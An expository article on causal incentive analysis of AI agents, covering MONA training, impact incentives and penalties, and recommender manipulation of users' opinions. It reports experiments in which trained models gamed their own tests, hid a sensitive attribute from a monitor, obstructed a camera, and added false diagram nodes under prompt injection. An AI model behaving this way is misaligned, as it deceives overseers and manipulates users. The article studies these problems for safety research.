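Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over the whole task. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing the action's outcome. In the causal influence diagram for a single action, later states and rewards therefore have no path to the objective. By the paper's theorem, a MONA agent has instrumental control incentives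 only at the current step, while an ordinary agent has them at every later step too. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA does not require anyone to list the delicate variables in advance.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on better, held-back tests. Training with MONA lowered the measured reward but produced better code. In a second experiment, a model reviewing loan applications learned under ordinary training to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes, where a monitor would miss it, and then to use it in the decision. In a third, set in a simple grid world, the designers wanted the agent to score with one block, but an ordinarily trained agent obstructed a camera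 and then scored twice. MONA prevented the unwanted behaviour in both of these experiments.

The diagram shows which incentives remain under MONA. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action, and MONA does not prevent one-step hacks such as flattery. If approval depends on observed outcomes, the multi-step hacks can return. MONA also reduces performance, because the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues recommended MONA for research towards much more capable systems, but not for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

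In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model draw a causal influence diagram of its task, with utility nodes for helpfulness and safety. The model reads a text version of the diagram before each action and can revise the diagram as it learns more. In one test, a user asked an agent to share their latest message, which contained a verification code. The agent's diagram included a node for privacy violations, and the agent asked for consent first.

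With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the method raised the refusal rate on risky phone tasks to 80%, 54 percentage points higher than with a prompt that asked the model to consider safety. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, refusals rose from 31% to 47%, and the attack success rate fell from 54% to 42%. Each action cost about three times as much, so some of the improvement may come from the additional reasoning rather than the diagrams.

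These results do not test the incentive theorems, because Hahm and colleagues did not compute which incentives the diagrams allowed or check whether the agents behaved as the criteria predict. The diagrams could also be wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes added false nodes to their own diagrams when attackers planted instructions in what the agent read.

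## Impact incentives and the limits of the theory, 2024 to 2025

Rewarding the recommender with 2 + D removes its control incentive on the user's opinion, but the system still shows political posts, and the opinion still moves from 0 to 1. *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, criticised the redesigned recommender for this. Its designers agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. In 2021 they renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive", partly to make this clear.

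The 2021 theory had no concept for the side effect itself. Carey added one, the impact incentive, in the third chapter of his 2024 thesis. The chapter is also a journal-length paper, "Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact", which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, Shane Legg, Eric Langlois and Chris van Merwijk. They released it in June 2025 as a revision of the 2020 paper.

### The definition

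To define an impact incentive on a variable W, the modeller chooses a baseline policy π′, a distance function δ and a threshold c above zero. The distance between two values is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. W has an impact incentive if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c.

Here W_π is the value of W under the optimal policy, and W_π′ is its value under the baseline policy, with the same sources of chance.

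For the recommender with the objective 2 + D, a natural baseline is to show inert posts, and a natural distance is the absolute difference between opinions. The optimal policy leaves the opinion at 1 and the baseline leaves it at 0, a distance of 1, so opinion has an impact incentive for any threshold below 1. If the baseline were to show political posts, the distance would be 0 and there would be no impact incentive.

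As with control incentives, a tie between optimal policies can hide the problem. If posts with catchy headlines also scored 3 but did not change opinions, one optimal policy would have no impact on opinion, so there would be no impact incentive. The system might still choose political posts.

The thesis's printed definition of an impact incentive restricts W to variables that are not downstream of the decision. No policy can affect such a variable, so under this definition no impact incentive could exist. The theorem that follows requires W to be downstream, so the restriction appears to be a mistake.

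The printed definition also requires an expected distance to exceed c "for some" setting of the sources of chance, but once those sources are fixed, there is nothing left to average. Suppose political posts have a 1% chance of changing the user's opinion. The average distance is 0.01, but the distance is 1 in the cases where the opinion changes. If c is 0.5, there is an impact incentive if one such case is enough, but not if the average has to exceed c. A designer worried about rare but serious harm would probably prefer the first reading.

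### The criterion and its proof

A diagram admits an impact incentive on W if and only if W and at least one utility node are both downstream of the decision. W does not have to affect utility. In the diagram for Carey's hypothetical clicks, one path runs from the posts to the user's actual opinions and another to the hypothetical clicks. No path through the actual opinions reaches the objective, so the diagram rules out a control incentive on them but still admits an impact incentive.

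The soundness proof rules out an impact incentive in two cases. If W is not downstream of the decision, it takes the same value under every policy, so its distance from the baseline is always 0. If no utility node is downstream of the decision, every policy earns the same utility, so all policies are optimal, including the baseline, whose distance from itself is 0.

To prove completeness, suppose that W and a utility node U are both downstream of D. Let D be 0 or 1, and let the variables along both paths copy it. The optimal policy chooses D = 1, which makes both U and W equal to 1. A baseline that always chooses D = 0 makes W equal to 0. The distance between 1 and 0 is positive, so it exceeds some threshold, and W has an impact incentive.

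This criterion rules out much less than the path criterion for control incentives. Designers seldom build a system whose decisions cannot affect its objective, so the condition on utility nearly always holds, leaving only the condition that the decision can affect W. In the fuller recommender diagram, the criterion rules out an impact incentive on the user's original opinions and on the system's model of them, but not on the influenced opinions. Judging whether the influence is large enough to matter requires a baseline and numbers.

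### Control without impact

Carey says that an impact incentive applies to every variable with an instrumental control incentive, as well as to those affected by predictable side effects. This is true of diagrams, because a path from the decision through a variable W to utility puts both W and a utility node downstream of the decision. Any diagram that admits the control incentive on W therefore also admits the impact incentive.

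It is not always true of a particular model. One counterexample is the earlier app that asks its questions in English or French, with an answer form that automatically uses the same language. Let D be 0 for English and 1 for French, let the form's language be W = D, and let utility be 1 if W = D and 0 otherwise. The languages always match, so every policy has utility 1 and is optimal. Any baseline the modeller picks is therefore optimal, and its distance from itself is 0, so the form's language has no impact incentive.

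It does have a control incentive under the 2020 definition, because every policy relies on the form changing to match the questions.

The remark is correct if the control incentive requires one alternative decision d that works for all optimal policies, which the wording in the thesis leaves open. Suppose the baseline is "always choose d". If an optimal policy always left W at its baseline value, replacing W with W_d would not change utility, so there would be no control incentive. When there is a control incentive, every optimal policy must therefore sometimes move W away from the baseline. If the variables have finitely many possible values, some threshold is small enough to register the difference. This stricter reading makes the two concepts consistent, but it also implies that the app does not rely on its form.

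The counterexample depends on French and English questions earning exactly the same amount. If French questions earned even slightly more, French would be the only optimal choice, and the form's language would have an impact incentive relative to an English baseline.

### Penalising change

AI safety researchers had already proposed limiting side effects with an impact measure, a penalty in an agent's objective for moving a variable away from a baseline value. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein developed one version in 2017, and Victoria Krakovna and colleagues another in 2018. Carey interprets these proposals as limits on the size of an impact incentive. He writes the objective as U + λδ but must mean U − λδ, since a penalty is subtracted. Here λ sets how much utility the agent should give up to avoid one unit of change.

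Applied to the redesigned recommender, with inert posts as the baseline, the objective is

2 + D − λ|O − 0|.

Inert posts score 2 and political posts score 3 − λ. The system shows political posts when λ is below 1 and inert posts when λ is above 1, and the two options tie when λ is 1. With real clicks as the reward, political posts would score 6 − λ, so λ would have to exceed 4 before the system switched to inert posts. The penalty must outweigh everything the agent gains from the decision, including any gain from manipulation.

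The penalty also brings back the control incentive that the redesign removed. With λ = 0.5, the system shows political posts and scores 2.5, but it would score 3 if the user's opinion stayed where inert posts would have left it. With λ = 2, it shows inert posts and scores 2, but it would score 0 if the user held the opinion that political posts would have produced. The user's opinion affects the score for any λ above zero, so the system has an incentive to keep that opinion close to the baseline.

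Whether this is desirable depends on the baseline. Suppose a user's friends change the user's opinion to 1 regardless of what the recommender does. The recommender can also show corrective posts, which return the opinion to 0 and score 1.5 before any penalty. Let λ be 2:

| Posts shown | Score if the baseline is the user's starting opinion | Score if the baseline is the opinion after inert posts |
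|---|---|---|
| Inert | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |
| Political | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| Corrective | 1.5 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |

If the baseline is the starting opinion, the system tries to reverse the friends' influence. If the baseline is the opinion after inert posts, the system leaves that influence in place and shows political posts, which no longer change anything. A path-specific objective would lead to the same choice as the second baseline.

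In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes the popular stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. It gives an agent no incentive to interfere with other processes or to offset the effects of its own actions, but it ignores delayed effects. If a post radicalised a user a week after they read it, the system would receive no penalty on the day it showed the post. A week later, doing nothing would lead to the same radicalisation, so the system would have no reason to prevent it.

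Penalising delayed effects can create the opposite problem, an incentive to offset them. If the penalty covered what users know, a system that had taught someone a skill could reduce its later penalties by making that person forget it. Flo describes a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding this incentive.

### Choosing between a penalty and a path-specific objective

Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is deliberate manipulation. This objective lets users' opinions drift for other reasons, so they can still discover new interests. He recommends an impact measure when designers have a clear idea of how the variable should behave and want to prevent any departure from it. For example, politically motivated authors might use a recommender to draw people into extremism, even though this change does not help the recommender meet its objective. An impact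 measure would penalize the change, which would give the system an incentive to suppress their posts.

A path-specific objective is safe only if side effects on the variable are unlikely to be harmful. An impact measure does not need that assumption, but someone must decide which opinions count as the baseline and how bad it is to move away from them. Farquhar and colleagues hoped to avoid that judgement for political views when they classed them as delicate.

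To calculate the penalty for one user, both methods also require designers to know what that user would have thought after seeing inert posts, which nobody observes. Carey suggests comparing populations instead. Designers can show political posts to one random group and inert posts to another, then compare the groups' distributions of opinion using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

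This is easier to measure, but it can miss large changes in individuals. Suppose half of all users hold opinion 0 and half hold opinion 1, and the recommender switches everyone to the opposite view. Every individual has moved by 1, but the overall distribution is still half and half, so the divergence is 0 and there is no penalty.

Carey also considers quantilisation, Jessica Taylor's proposal for guaranteeing a limit on how far an agent's policy diverges from a trusted one. Limiting how far the choice of posts diverges from the trusted policy also limits how far the distribution of opinions can diverge. But quantilisation does not exactly fit the formal definition of an impact incentive, because the definition compares individual values and the divergence compares distributions. Carey leaves a version of the definition for distributions to future work.

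### Redrawing the agent

Whether an effect is a means or a side effect can depend on which part of a system the modeller treats as the agent. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example about Q-learning, a common type of reinforcement learning. A Q-learner estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate.

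In the recommender example with its original numbers, the system chooses posts D, the user's next opinion is S′ = D, and the reward is R = 2 + D + 3S′. If the whole Q-learner is the agent, its goal is the reward R. A path runs from D through S′ to R, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the user's opinion. Resetting the opinion to its value after inert posts reduces the reward from 6 to 3.

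Now treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent. Its goal is the estimate, which training has made equal to the expected reward for each action:

q(D) = 2 + 4D.

The estimate depends directly on the chosen posts, and no arrow runs from the user's next opinion to the estimate, so resetting the opinion leaves the estimate at 6. The opinion no longer has a control incentive, and the change in opinion is a side effect. Yet the same program still shows the same posts, and three of the six clicks still come from the changed opinion. Any harmful influence could be just as finely tuned to the system's reward as before.

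The second diagram does show an impact incentive, because both the opinion and the estimate are downstream of the decision. A designer who checked only for control incentives could miss the danger. Carey adds that drawing the estimator as a second agent, whose goal is to predict rewards accurately, would not change which variables meet the control criterion.

This matters for methods such as MONA, which scores an action by an overseer's estimate of its later usefulness. A diagram of one MONA decision also has no path from later states to the objective, but the estimate is made differently. The Q-learner fits its estimates to the rewards that past actions produced, so they reflect any past success at manipulation, whereas a MONA overseer must judge the action without seeing its outcome. A diagram of a single choice omits how the estimates were made, so the missing path is reassuring only if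 the designer also knows where the score comes from.

A possible remedy is to identify the decisions from more basic causal facts instead of leaving the choice to the modeller. Zachary Kenton and colleagues worked on this in 2023, assuming that the mechanisms setting different variables can change independently. Carey notes that the result still depends on which variables the modeller treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary physical quantities.

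### Several decisions

The main theorems cover one decision, but most recommenders choose posts repeatedly. Extending the theorems is difficult because an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey illustrates this with a combination lock that has two dials and the code 9, 9. The agent sets one dial and then the other, and earns 1 if the lock opens. If the first dial is at 9, the position of the second dial has a control incentive, because only 9 opens the lock. If the first dial is at 8, no position of the second dial can open the lock, so the incentive disappears.

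Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive. The incentive at a decision can be present for:

- every policy at the other decisions;
- every optimal policy;
- at least one optimal policy;
- at least one policy of any kind.

Each version implies the next one down the list. For the second dial, the control incentive is present in every version except the first.

The criteria for single decisions can still rule out all four. Suppose we treat every decision except one as an ordinary chance variable. If the diagram then fails the criterion for a response, control or impact incentive, that incentive is absent at the remaining decision in every version. This is because a policy at the other decisions is a set of functions for those variables, and the criterion already covers every such set. If the diagram meets the criterion, some policy at the other decisions may create the incentive,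 but that policy need not be optimal.

Studying one decision at a time can also miss what several decisions do together. Suppose the recommender chooses posts twice, and either political post is enough to change the user's opinion to 1. Clicks are

U = 2 + D₁ + D₂ + 3O.

The only optimal policy is to show political posts both times, which gets 7 clicks. If the first post were inert, the second would still change the user's opinion, so the first decision has neither a control incentive nor an impact incentive on opinion under the optimal policy. The same is true of the second decision. Yet together the two posts change the user's opinion and gain 3 clicks as a result. Only the fourth version of the control incentive detects this, because the first post would matter if the second were inert. An auditor of a recommender that makes thousands of choices would therefore need to test sequences of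 posts as well as individual ones.

### Other agents and changing structures

The theorems treat everyone except the agent as part of the environment. Carey expects that modelling other people or systems as agents would remove some incentives and add others. If the others also choose optimally, their behaviour is more limited than that of an arbitrary environment, so some incentives that a single-agent diagram allows could not arise. But others may learn the agent's policy and respond to it. Users who discover that a recommender often pushes political posts might trust it less and click less, even when the post in front of them is inert. The policy would then affect clicks through a path missing from the original diagram, and the single-agent criterion could wrongly rule out an incentive. Lewis Hammond and colleagues formalised multi-agent diagrams in 2023, but Carey leaves the full analysis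 of incentives in them to future work.

Some problems do not fit a fixed diagram because the later variables and their causes depend on what happens earlier. For example, one post might lead a user to join a discussion group, where other members shape the user's opinions, while another might lead the user to log off. A tree of possible events can represent such problems, and Carey suggests developing graphical criteria for these trees.

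At the other extreme, designers may have enough experimental data to estimate a system's effects directly. Carey accepts that they would then have little need for the incentive concepts or their criteria. He suggests that future methods could combine limited data with partial knowledge of the causal structure.
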